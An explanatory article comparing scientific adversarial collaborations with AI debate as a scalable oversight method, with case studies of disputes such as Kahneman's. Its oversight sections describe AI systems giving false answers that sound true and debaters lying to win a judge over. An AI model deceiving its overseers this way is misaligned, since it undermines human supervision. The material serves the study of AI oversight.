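# Lessons from adversarial collaborations in science for multi-agent AI oversight

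## How adversarial collaboration and AI debate work

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who hold opposing views (the disputants) design a study together to test where their predictions differ, and they publish the outcome together whichever side it favours. A neutral party, the arbiter, often runs the procedure and may collect or analyse the data. The method comes from psychology, and most examples are still from that field.

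AI debate is a way of supervising AI. Two AI systems (the debaters) argue for and against a claim before a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model that could not easily check the claim alone. Three researchers at the AI company OpenAI proposed it in 2018. AI debate and adversarial collaboration have separate histories but rest on the same idea, that an opponent who knows the subject has reason to look for errors and can find ones that an outsider would miss.

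### The usual course of a scientific dispute

Scientists usually argue in journals. One team publishes a finding, a critic publishes a rebuttal, the first team replies, and the critic responds again. Meanwhile, each side keeps running its own experiments with its own methods and tries to persuade the rest of the field. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, took part in several such exchanges over his research on errors of judgement and came to see them as wasted effort. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) quotes his 2003 complaint that hardly anyone in them "ever admits an error or acknowledges learning anything from the other".

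In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman described what he called "angry science". A critic typically summarises the opposing position as a caricature, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature and declares the whole position defeated. The strongest arguments go unanswered, so readers learn little about which view is right. These disputes also have no natural end. At the time of the lecture, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer was still criticising Kahneman's work, 37 years after publishing his first critique of it.

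Even courteous disputants often use one word for different things, or measure the same thing in different ways, without sorting out which they are doing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) gives the example of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. One group found that nudges had a small to medium effect on behaviour, and another found no effect in the same data after making different assumptions. Each result is defensible, but together they do not settle whether nudges work. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the freedom behavioural scientists have in deciding how to measure a concept, which lets a theorist pick the measure that protects a favoured theory. Preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data, does not remove that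 freedom, because the plan can itself specify a slanted test.

Kahneman thought that theorists mostly slant their experiments unintentionally. They choose among possible experiments by intuition, which leads them to ones that are likely to support their theories. An opponent with a say in the design pushes for experiments that might prove them wrong.

### The steps of an adversarial collaboration

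*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) set out the best-known protocol for adversarial collaboration, which the three researchers developed from their own dispute. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student with a record of political activism, and asked people how probable various statements about her were. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she was a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig had found that the error could disappear when the question asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Where it persisted, he suspected that some people had taken "and" to mean "or", as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

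The disputants first have to find a question on which their views imply different results. Hertwig and Kahneman both expected the conjunction error to disappear with the wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so testing that wording could not distinguish their theories. They disagreed about "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that this wording would also remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

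If the disagreement runs deep, the protocol advises the disputants to ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, and here they chose Barbara Mellers. The arbiter coordinates the work, settles disputes over the design and collects the data. The disputants then agree on the details of a first study. Each names results that would at least partly change their mind and says in advance how they would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter writes all this down, because people later remember their predictions differently. Fixing the predictions, methods and meaning of each result before anyone knows the result is called precommitment, and the exchange of critiques and replies in journals does not include it.

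Under the protocol, the disputants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, because people tend to think of new explanations when they get a result they dislike. Each side can then propose one further experiment. In the Linda dispute, each man's further experiment came out in his favour. Hertwig had asked for a version without filler items, the unrelated categories that participants judged alongside the ones of interest. Kahneman had asked for a version with five filler items and a ranking task.

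Publication is joint as well. The arbiter may write the introduction, results and agreed conclusions, and the disputants add separate discussions of their remaining disagreements, at a length fixed beforehand. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one disputant if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman used separate discussions in their own article, and they opened it by admitting that they had disagreed at the start and still did.

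### Origins and present use

Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new, although Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988. Four months later the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) in which Mellers and colleagues apologised to the three. Latham and Erez both studied goals at work. Latham thought that letting people help set a goal made little difference to their commitment or performance, Erez thought it mattered, and each had experiments in support.

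Christopher Castille describes what followed in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham and Erez went through each other's studies and then, with Locke as mediator, listed the procedural differences that might explain their conflicting results. Some of these had never appeared in print. For instance, Latham's experimenters gave instructions in a friendly, supportive way, and Erez's did not. Latham and Erez then designed four experiments together, each directing two, and resolved most of the dispute. Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", knew nothing of this when he developed his own version in the 1990s, during a friendly disagreement with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec about whether people regret what they did more than what they failed to do.

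He hoped that the practice would become normal, but it has not. In 2022, Isch and colleagues searched the literature for adversarial collaborations that had produced new data. They found 18, including projects that others recommended to them, though they expected to have missed some. One of the 18 had broken down before the collaborators produced a joint paper.

The main attempt to make the method common is the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which the behavioural scientist Cory Clark leads in partnership with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The project asks disputants to describe each other's position in terms the other side accepts as fair, design a test that both consider fair and capable of changing their minds, and publish jointly whatever the result. Clark has often served as the neutral party herself. She said in an interview for *In the pursuit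 of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) that everyone must name a possible finding that would lead them to modify their view at least slightly. The project lists nine main collaborations, on questions such as whether implicit racial bias predicts discrimination and whether psychology is politically biased. Two have appeared in journals, two are under review, and the rest are at earlier stages. The project also gives an award to pairs of early-career researchers who take on a joint study.

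Researchers have recently begun using language models as assistants in adversarial collaborations. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used them in a dispute over how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the competing claims from the published exchange and drafted experimental designs, which the disputing researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. In AI debate, by contrast, the AI systems are the opposing parties.

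### Scalable oversight and AI debate

AI debate is meant to address a problem in supervising AI systems. Developers train these systems partly by having people score their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. This works when people can recognise a good answer. When they cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training rewards answers for sounding true, even if they are false. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Some of the evaluation requires human judgement, and even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly.

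*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate for this purpose. In the simplest form of the game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning. The debater who speaks second may have an advantage, and one remedy is to have both make their statements simultaneously in each round. The debates are mainly for training, and a system trained this way can afterwards answer questions without a debate.

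Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow the single line of argument they think will decide the question, rather than listing all the merits of both places, until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

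Debate depends on the three authors' claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training will favour honesty. They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others. It also assumes that the debaters are evenly matched, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using two copies of the same model is the obvious way to match them.

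An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, shows how much a weak judge might gain. Put a fast algorithm H in the judge's place, which looks at a question q and returns yes or no. Working alone, H can handle only problems that are easy to solve, the class P. If an AI system supplies an argument x for H to check, the pair can handle problems whose solutions are easy to check, the class NP, and the answer to q is yes when

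∃x H(q, x),

that is, when some argument x exists that H accepts. With an opponent that may reply y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y):

some argument exists that H still accepts after every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns may grow in proportion to some fixed power of the question's length, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a similarly modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

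Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, a total that the judge cannot check. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and after about thirty splits the two disagree over a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge does only this test and some additions, yet Alice loses if her total is false. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Much of the later theory, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, concerns protocols for which such guarantees can be proved.

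### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers can test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions that expert. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their experts, mostly student debaters, had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and the judge chose between two answers to a question about it. In the debates, each expert defended one answer. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. A debater's score was log₂ p, where p was the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. If the judge gave one answer a probability of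 80 per cent, the debater defending it scored −0.32 and the other scored −2.32.

The consultant followed the same rules as a debater but had twice the space, so the judge received as much text per round as in a debate. The consultant defended a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultations. Later work, including *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), has found that the benefit depends on the judge.

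In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael described consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which one model tries to satisfy one rater. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also in the same position as a consultancy judge. But few chatbots are instructed to defend a falsehood half the time, so a gain over a consultant with those instructions may overstate what debate adds in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a milder version in which no model has to argue for a falsehood. The judge sees an answer from a stronger model, with a critic in the debate and without one in the consultancy.

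### Discussion followed by a vote

The phrase "multi-agent debate" often refers to a different procedure from judged debate. In the version *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. The majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer. No separate judge decides, and no model is assigned to defeat another. This procedure is meant to make the group's answer more accurate, whereas judged debate is meant to help an overseer who knows less than the debaters.

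Evidence about one kind of system is therefore of little use in judging the other. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of discussion from the effect of pooling several answers, and finds that majority voting accounts for most of the improvement. For one small model, voting without any discussion raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 72 to 77 per cent. This is a reason to doubt the value of discussion among cooperating models, but it doesn't show whether an opponent with an incentive to find errors helps a judge.

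### The two procedures side by side

The parts of an adversarial collaboration and a judged debate correspond only roughly. An arbiter keeps the procedure fair and need not say who is right, while a judge has to give a verdict. The larger difference is that adversarial collaborators can run an experiment when they can't settle a dispute by argument. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how people would respond to the phrase "and are", so Mellers tested it on hundreds of students, and the answers surprised both men. Most AI debates have no such step, and the judge decides based on the transcript.

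Some designs let the debaters present evidence as well as arguments. Irving and colleagues allow them to reveal small parts of an image or document that is too large for the judge to take in, as long as they cannot falsify what they reveal. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Quotations work the same way in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. But they only show the judge existing facts and, unlike a scientific experiment, cannot produce facts that neither side had.

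| Part | Adversarial collaboration | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing sides | Disputants: researchers or teams | Debaters: AI systems, often copies of one model |
| Neutral party | Arbiter, who runs the procedure | Judge, who decides which side is right |
| Shared product | A joint study | A transcript |
| Commitment in advance | Predictions, and what each result would mean | Usually only the answer to defend |
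| Ending | A joint article, with any remaining disagreement | A verdict for one side |
| New data (the largest difference) | Disputants or arbiter collect them | Usually none; debaters exchange arguments and sometimes excerpts |

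## Which disputes between rival researchers were settled and which stalled

An adversarial collaboration can succeed by changing a disputant's mind, settling the question with evidence, or defining the question better. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, researchers can settle a narrow question without anyone giving up their theory, or clarify a dispute without bringing it closer to an end. Mellers and colleagues thought it enough for a project to produce surprising results, insightful discussion and hypotheses that others could test.

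Of eight well-known adversarial collaborations, two settled their question or came close, two settled part of it, and in four, each side kept most of its original view.

### Goal setting

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people should help set their own goals at work. According to SIOP's summary, Erez argued that people perform better when they have accepted a goal after discussing it in a group.

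Latham and Erez ran joint experiments, which they published with Locke in 1988, and traced most of their conflict to how each had treated people who were assigned a goal instead of helping to choose it. Latham's experimenters had been friendlier and had given these people a reason for the goal, while Erez's had simply told them what it was. An assigned goal worked about as well as a jointly chosen one when the experimenter explained it, but worse when the experimenter did not.

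Neither laboratory had to withdraw a finding, because each one's earlier results were right for the instructions it had used. The answer to the original question became conditional. Participation helps most when the alternative is an unexplained order.

### Income and happiness

Kahneman's dispute with the happiness researcher Matthew Killingsworth began with two conflicting findings on whether people with higher incomes are happier. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. The survey asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had felt enjoyment, worry or sadness during a lot of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income and then levelled off. The often-quoted turning point of $75,000 is only the midpoint of the survey's income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

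Killingsworth used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?", typically three times a day for several weeks. He received about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". In 2021 he reported that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, and that it rose linearly with the logarithm of income. This means that each doubling of income brings the same gain, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000.

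*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman resolved their dispute, with Mellers as facilitator. They first agreed that both studies had produced valid results and that Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive. They then had to explain how both patterns could exist in the same data. They suspected that an unhappy minority stopped benefiting from extra income at some point while everyone else kept gaining, and they looked for this in Killingsworth's existing data.

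They also specified that the levelling off should appear near $100,000, because the upper end of Kahneman and Deaton's income band, $90,000, came to about $97,000 after inflation. They looked for it using quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of happiness instead of the average. The 15th percentile, for example, is the score that separates the least happy 15 per cent of people at a given income from the rest. The table gives the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income on either side of $100,000.

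| Percentile of happiness | Slope below $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness almost stopped rising once income passed $100,000. For happier people it kept rising at about the same rate, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which neither man had expected. Killingsworth had originally looked only at averages, where the flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest partly cancelled out and helped produce a straight line.

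The joint analysis also explained why Kahneman and Deaton had overstated the flattening. Among people with high incomes, the average score on the survey's positive questions was 89 per cent of the maximum. Most happy people had little room to score higher, so the questions could not show whether they became happier. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a test that nearly all healthy elderly people pass, which measures dementia but is poor at measuring differences in normal mental ability. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, and their result was correct for unhappiness.

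The evidence for the flattening is stronger than the evidence for the steepening. A change in slope as large as the one at the 15th percentile would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 times (p = 0.0002). The steepening at the 85th percentile had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after the usual correction for testing five percentiles. Both are small adjustments to a small effect. Median happiness was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The data compare people with different incomes, so they cannot show how a raise would change one person's happiness.

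Still, Kahneman and Killingsworth each revised a published conclusion. Kahneman accepted that the levelling off applied only to the unhappiest people, and Killingsworth accepted that his straight line concealed two bends. Deaton took no part, and the article includes a note that readers should not assume he agrees. Killingsworth and colleagues say luck helped, because the two studies matched more closely than social scientists can normally expect, even when their hypothesis is right.

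### Regret

Kahneman claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. He imagined two investors who both hold shares in company A and would have made far more money from company B. One never owned shares in B, while the other sold shares in B to buy A. Kahneman expected the second investor to feel worse, and he had data to support this. Gilovich and Medvec then found that old people spend much more time regretting things they never did than things they did. Kahneman answered that these regrets were wistful, almost pleasant, and that old people don't really reproach themselves over them.

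Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman tested their competing views in *Varieties of regret* (1998), which reported three studies of the emotions that accompany regret. Regrets about actions mainly brought "hot" emotions such as anger. Regrets about inaction brought both nostalgia, as Kahneman had argued, and misery, as Gilovich and Medvec had argued. The three researchers described the outcome as a partial resolution. Kahneman later said in a lecture that everyone had been wrong.

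The studies didn't determine which kind of regret is worse overall, but they showed that the word "regret" had been used for at least three different feelings. Both sides could therefore have good evidence and still seem to contradict each other.

### Loss aversion

*Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) addressed a disagreement between Kahneman and four British economists about how buyers experience spending money. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it, partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Sellers ask for more because they are losing the object. The British group thought that buyers also experience the money they pay as a loss, while Kahneman thought that they treat it as a gain they go without, which hurts less.

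A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that gaining a mug is worth as much to someone as gaining v pounds, and that losses count λ times as much as gains. A seller will want λv pounds for the mug. A buyer who treats the payment as a forgone gain will pay up to v. A buyer who treats it as a loss will pay only up to the price p at which

λp = v, so that p = v/λ.

If v is £4 and λ is 2, the seller asks for £8, and the buyer offers £4 on Kahneman's view but only £2 on the British group's. The ratio of the selling price to the buying price is λ in the first case and λ² in the second. To test the two views, researchers can ask other people to choose between receiving the mug and receiving money. These people lose nothing either way, so they should value the mug at £4. If buyers offer less than that, they are treating the payment as a loss.

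Each side had an earlier experiment that supported its own version. The joint experiment was broadly consistent with payments being losses, which favours the British group, but it may not have fully settled the dispute. In a 2003 working paper, *Is there loss aversion in buying?*, Bateman and colleagues wrote that the results "do not decisively resolve the question in dispute". The abstract of the 2005 article reports the same broad consistency but omits that caveat.

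### The Linda problem

The dispute between Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman over Linda, the imaginary bank teller, is documented in much more detail. Before the collaboration, Hertwig had asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit various descriptions. They estimated on average that 132 were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", which is impossible if "and" has its logical meaning. For "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125. Almost a third of the students who judged the "and" version asked the experimenter what it meant. Hertwig took these results as evidence that the error came from the wording.

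In the joint experiments, students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, and a different group judged each description. In the first experiment, each student also judged high school teachers, an unrelated filler category. The table gives the average estimates that Mellers and colleagues obtained for the wordings most relevant to the dispute.

| Description | Experiment 1: one filler item | Experiment 2: no filler items | Experiment 3: five filler items and a ranking |
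|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

Experiment 1 went against Hertwig, because his clearer wording, "and are", prevented the error no better than plain "and". Both men had also predicted that "who are" would remove the error, and it did not. Students also read a second story, about a bohemian named James, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans and artists. The error did not appear with any wording of that story.

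The researchers began to suspect the filler items while trying to explain the difference between Linda and James. Experiment 2 left out the fillers at Hertwig's request, and the results matched what he had originally predicted for Experiment 1. The error remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are" and "who are". Kahneman thought people reason more analytically about a description they see on its own, and that comparing it with other categories encourages them to judge by resemblance. The error came back in Experiment 3, his own follow-up, even with "and are".

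The researchers stopped there. They had found that the filler items mattered a great deal, which neither side had foreseen, but this did not favour either theory. Hertwig could say that clear wording removes the error when people judge a description by itself, and Kahneman could say that this situation is unusual and that the error returns when people compare options. The collaboration was also harder on them than the published article suggests. Kahneman said in his lecture that it took a long time and was sometimes quite unpleasant, because he and Hertwig both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. They have been on cordial terms since.

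Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, who had no part in the original dispute, repeated the comparison with 1,032 participants. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), they report that participants made the error with the Linda story and that they found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes it, which favours Kahneman. But they found no such error with the James story, so whatever causes the error does not operate in every description of this type.

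### Staring and eye movements

In the goal-setting and income disputes, each side accepted that the other had observed something real. In two other collaborations, one side began by doubting that there was any effect.

Marilyn Schlitz, a researcher who thinks there is good evidence for psychic abilities, and Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, studied whether people can sense that someone out of sight is staring at them. In two joint studies, they each ran sessions with the same equipment and procedure, but only Schlitz found an effect. *Of two minds* (2006), by Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, reports a third study meant to find out what about the experimenter had made the difference. The earlier pattern did not recur, so they could not investigate its cause. The result gave neither of them a reason to change their mind, because a sceptic can attribute Schlitz's first results to chance or an undetected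 flaw, while a proponent can say the new study failed to recreate the right conditions.

Dora Matzke and colleagues took up a dispute about memory in *The effect of horizontal eye movements on free recall* (2015). Several studies had found that people remember more words from a list if they first move their eyes from side to side for a short time, but a few others had not. Proponents and sceptics agreed on what they considered the best design, wrote down their expectations, preregistered the analysis and promised to submit the results to a journal whatever they were.

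As the sceptics had predicted, the eye movements did not improve recall. The two sides then disagreed about what this meant for the older studies. The sceptics suggested that questionable research practices might explain some of the earlier positive findings. The proponents replied with a p-curve analysis, which examines the significant p-values in a published literature. If researchers have merely selected results that happen to fall below 0.05, many of the p-values should lie just under that limit, whereas a real effect produces more very small ones. The proponents argued that the older p-values looked like those of a real effect.

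The joint study answered its question, and the careful planning made the answer hard to dismiss. But the study didn't settle the wider dispute, because the proponents could accept the new result and still trust the earlier ones.

### Working memory

One experiment may be too little to change a researcher's mind, and the longest of these projects tests that possibility. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan et al., 2020) describes how three laboratories in different countries, each with its own theory of working memory (the small amount of information that people can hold in mind while they think), worked together for several years. They studied how well younger and older adults remember letters while doing arithmetic. The laboratories preregistered their predictions, methods and analyses, and two of them ran each study at the same time so that nobody could blame an unwelcome result on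 one team's way of working.

The task was chosen because the theories predict different results. If the mind has separate resources for storing letters and for doing sums, a person should be able to do both at once almost as well as either alone. If both tasks draw on the same limited attention, each should interfere with the other.

Even so, no laboratory abandoned its theory. Cowan and colleagues argue that this is the normal outcome among senior researchers and that such projects have a different benefit. Because the theorists all have to account for the same growing body of results, their theories become more alike. The field also gains findings that all the rivals accept as valid, even if they interpret them differently. This progress is real but slow, and researchers who can always adapt their theory to the next result may never have to give it up.

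### Why some disputes ended and others did not

The table lists what each collaboration achieved. Most entries rely on the disputants' own accounts, and disputants have an interest in describing a long project as worthwhile.

| Dispute | Did anyone change their mind? | Did it settle the question? | Did it leave a better-defined question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Partly | Mostly | Yes, about when participation helps |
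| Income and happiness | Yes, both disputants | Yes, for the conflict between the two studies | Yes, about whose happiness levels off |
| Regret | Partly, on both sides | Partly | Yes, about which emotions regret involves |
| Loss aversion | No clear sign | Partly | Little change, as the question was already precise |
| Linda | No | No | Yes, about the role of filler items |
| Staring | No | No | Little change |
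| Eye movements | No | Only for the design they tested | Partly, as the argument moved to the older studies |
| Working memory | Views moved closer | No | Yes, with shared findings to explain |

Narrow disputes were not always settled. Latham and Erez, and Kahneman and Killingsworth, each resolved a specific conflict between findings. The eye-movement dispute was just as narrow, but the proponents did not concede, and the narrow question about loss aversion was only partly answered. The working-memory laboratories, which did not settle their dispute, were defending whole theories.

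Sharing raw data helped in the income dispute because Kahneman and Killingsworth could then look for both patterns in the same people. But it can't be essential, since Latham and Erez settled their dispute with new experiments. It also isn't enough, since the researchers who disagreed about nudges were already using the same data.

Disputes may have been easier to settle when the conflict came from a difference in method that both sides had overlooked. In the goal-setting dispute, the difference was the explanation that came with the goal. In the income dispute, it was a set of questions that could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Both differences explained the conflict and let each side keep its data. Hertwig and Kahneman also found an overlooked difference, the filler items, but each could fit it into his own theory, so it explained their results without reconciling their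 views. In the disputes over staring and eye movements, the two sides disagreed about whether the effect existed, which made it much harder to find an answer that preserved everyone's findings.

Strong commitment to a theory makes people harder to persuade. Kahneman learned this some 40 years before his lecture, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and he would get that result. Within minutes she would find an explanation that saved her view. When she finally designed a test of his theory and the result supported her, he did the same. Kahneman called this sudden ingenuity a gain of 15 IQ points. They took eight more years to publish the work, and neither changed their mind.

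Personality alone can't explain the different outcomes, though, because Kahneman was a disputant in four of the eight cases, and these range from the income dispute, which was settled, to the Linda dispute, which stalled. Mellers was the neutral party in both. Kahneman had more to lose in the Linda dispute, because the Linda problem was a famous demonstration of the general account of judgement he had worked on for decades. The flattening of happiness was a single finding, and the joint analysis let him keep a version of it. Eight cases are too few to tell whether the stakes or the discovery of an overlooked difference in methods explains the outcomes, since researchers found such a difference in the same disputes in which they had least to give up.

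In all three of the adversarial collaborations in which Kahneman had run new experiments, both sides made predictions that failed. He came to think such messy outcomes were both likely and desirable. Neither side was likely to concede anyway, so he thought it might be best for both to be wrong, because the results would then expose weaknesses in each theory. He also noticed that people can accept new evidence without changing their beliefs. After other researchers failed to reproduce many of the studies behind a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he publicly retracted the chapter, but his view of how the mind works stayed the same, and he could not name one important opinion that he had given up as a result.

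### What participants reported afterwards

To find out how common these outcomes are, Isch and colleagues wrote to all 87 participants in the 18 projects they had identified. A third of them replied (29 people from 13 projects, including three arbiters). Of these, 24 completed a ten-question survey and the others gave interviews. The researchers promised confidentiality to encourage frank answers, so readers cannot match the replies to particular disputes. The researchers sorted the answers into categories themselves.

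About 34 per cent of the respondents (roughly ten people) reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent (roughly seven) reported that they had not, and 41 per cent (roughly twelve) gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had changed position, so the 34 per cent may include people who answered yes only because their opponent had moved.

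In comments about how views had shifted, one respondent said their team had discovered that its own choice of analysis had partly caused a drastic conflict with the existing model. Another said the studies had shown when each side's intuition was correct. A third, who had seen little change, wrote that people do not change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

No respondent said that the results favoured the opponent. Many said that the results supported their own side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough given the evidence. Isch and colleagues consider several explanations. These projects may seldom produce a clear winner, people whose theories did well may have been more willing to reply, or disputants may have read the results in their own favour. The lack of clear winners can't be the whole explanation, because some collaborations,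 such as the eye-movement study, produced a result that only one side had predicted. Yet Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

The respondents were much more positive about the experience itself. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because the two sides had to agree on every choice of method. One described the start as nerve-racking because the opponent was about ten times more accomplished. But the most common answer about personal conflict was that there had been none, and most reported conflicts were minor. A majority rated the result better than their other work, and nobody rated it worse. Of the 29 respondents, 27 said they would do it again, though nine of them attached conditions, such as choosing the opponent very carefully. One said no, and one had retired and did not answer.

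These figures come only from people who finished, or nearly finished, a joint project. One of the 18 projects had broken down, and nobody from it replied. Others probably failed and were never written up in journals. This matters most for the figures on conflict, because a serious quarrel is one of the most likely reasons for a collaboration to collapse. A sample of completed projects will therefore contain few serious quarrels even if they are common. The figures on willingness to repeat the experience have the same weakness. The quality ratings are also less reliable because respondents were judging their own work. Two of the three researchers who ran the survey, Clark and Tetlock, also lead the project that promotes the method, though they state the limits of their sample plainly.

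The figures on belief change could be biased in either direction. Open-minded people may be more likely to start and finish a collaboration, which would make changes of mind look more common than they would be among scientists in general. But people whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer, which would hide some of the largest changes. Isch and colleagues also suspect that researchers who privately doubt their own theory avoid such projects, so the disputes with the most obvious losers never reach a joint test. To avoid some of these problems, Isch and colleagues recommend that future studies ask disputants what they believe before and after the collaboration, instead of relying on their memory.

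## The joint test of two theories of consciousness

Most of the collaborations described so far involved a few researchers and one kind of measurement. The Cogitate study was a much larger, seven-year project that tested two theories of consciousness on 256 people. Its organisers published the predictions, data and peer reviews along with the results, so outsiders can check what each side committed to in advance and how it responded when a prediction failed.

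Until then, researchers had mostly tested their own theories of consciousness with their own methods. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that one can predict which theory an experiment will support from its methods, without knowing its results.

### The two theories

According to global neuronal workspace theory ("workspace theory"), whose leading advocate is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, many brain circuits work in parallel without our being aware of them. We become conscious of a piece of information when a network of widely separated brain areas amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Supporters call the sudden burst of activity at that moment "ignition". The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is a central part of the network.

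Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, starts from properties that every experience has, such as being unified and specific. Supporters ask what a physical system must be like to have those properties, and conclude that its parts must affect one another in ways that do not reduce to the effects of separate pieces. Φ (phi) measures how irreducible the system is. According to the theory, an experience is identical to the system's structure of causes and effects. Supporters expect Φ to be highest in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the brain, where neighbouring neurons have dense, grid-like connections.

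### From the Seattle meeting to the *Nature* paper

The project began in March 2018 at a meeting in Seattle, according to the consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the work, had brought together researchers with opposing views. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the project and were in effect its arbiters. Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented integrated information theory. Kahneman was an adviser.

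Three of the study's researchers described the negotiations in a podcast interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information…*. Other theories were considered at first, but their proponents could opt out if they thought the experiments would not test their theory. Those who stayed had to sign a statement that the experiments would test it.

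The proponents had spoken of the front and the back of the brain, but nobody had yet published a list of the exact areas that each theory required, so the team had to go back and ask them. The team also found that some questions did not distinguish between the theories, because both could be right or because the answer mattered to only one of them.

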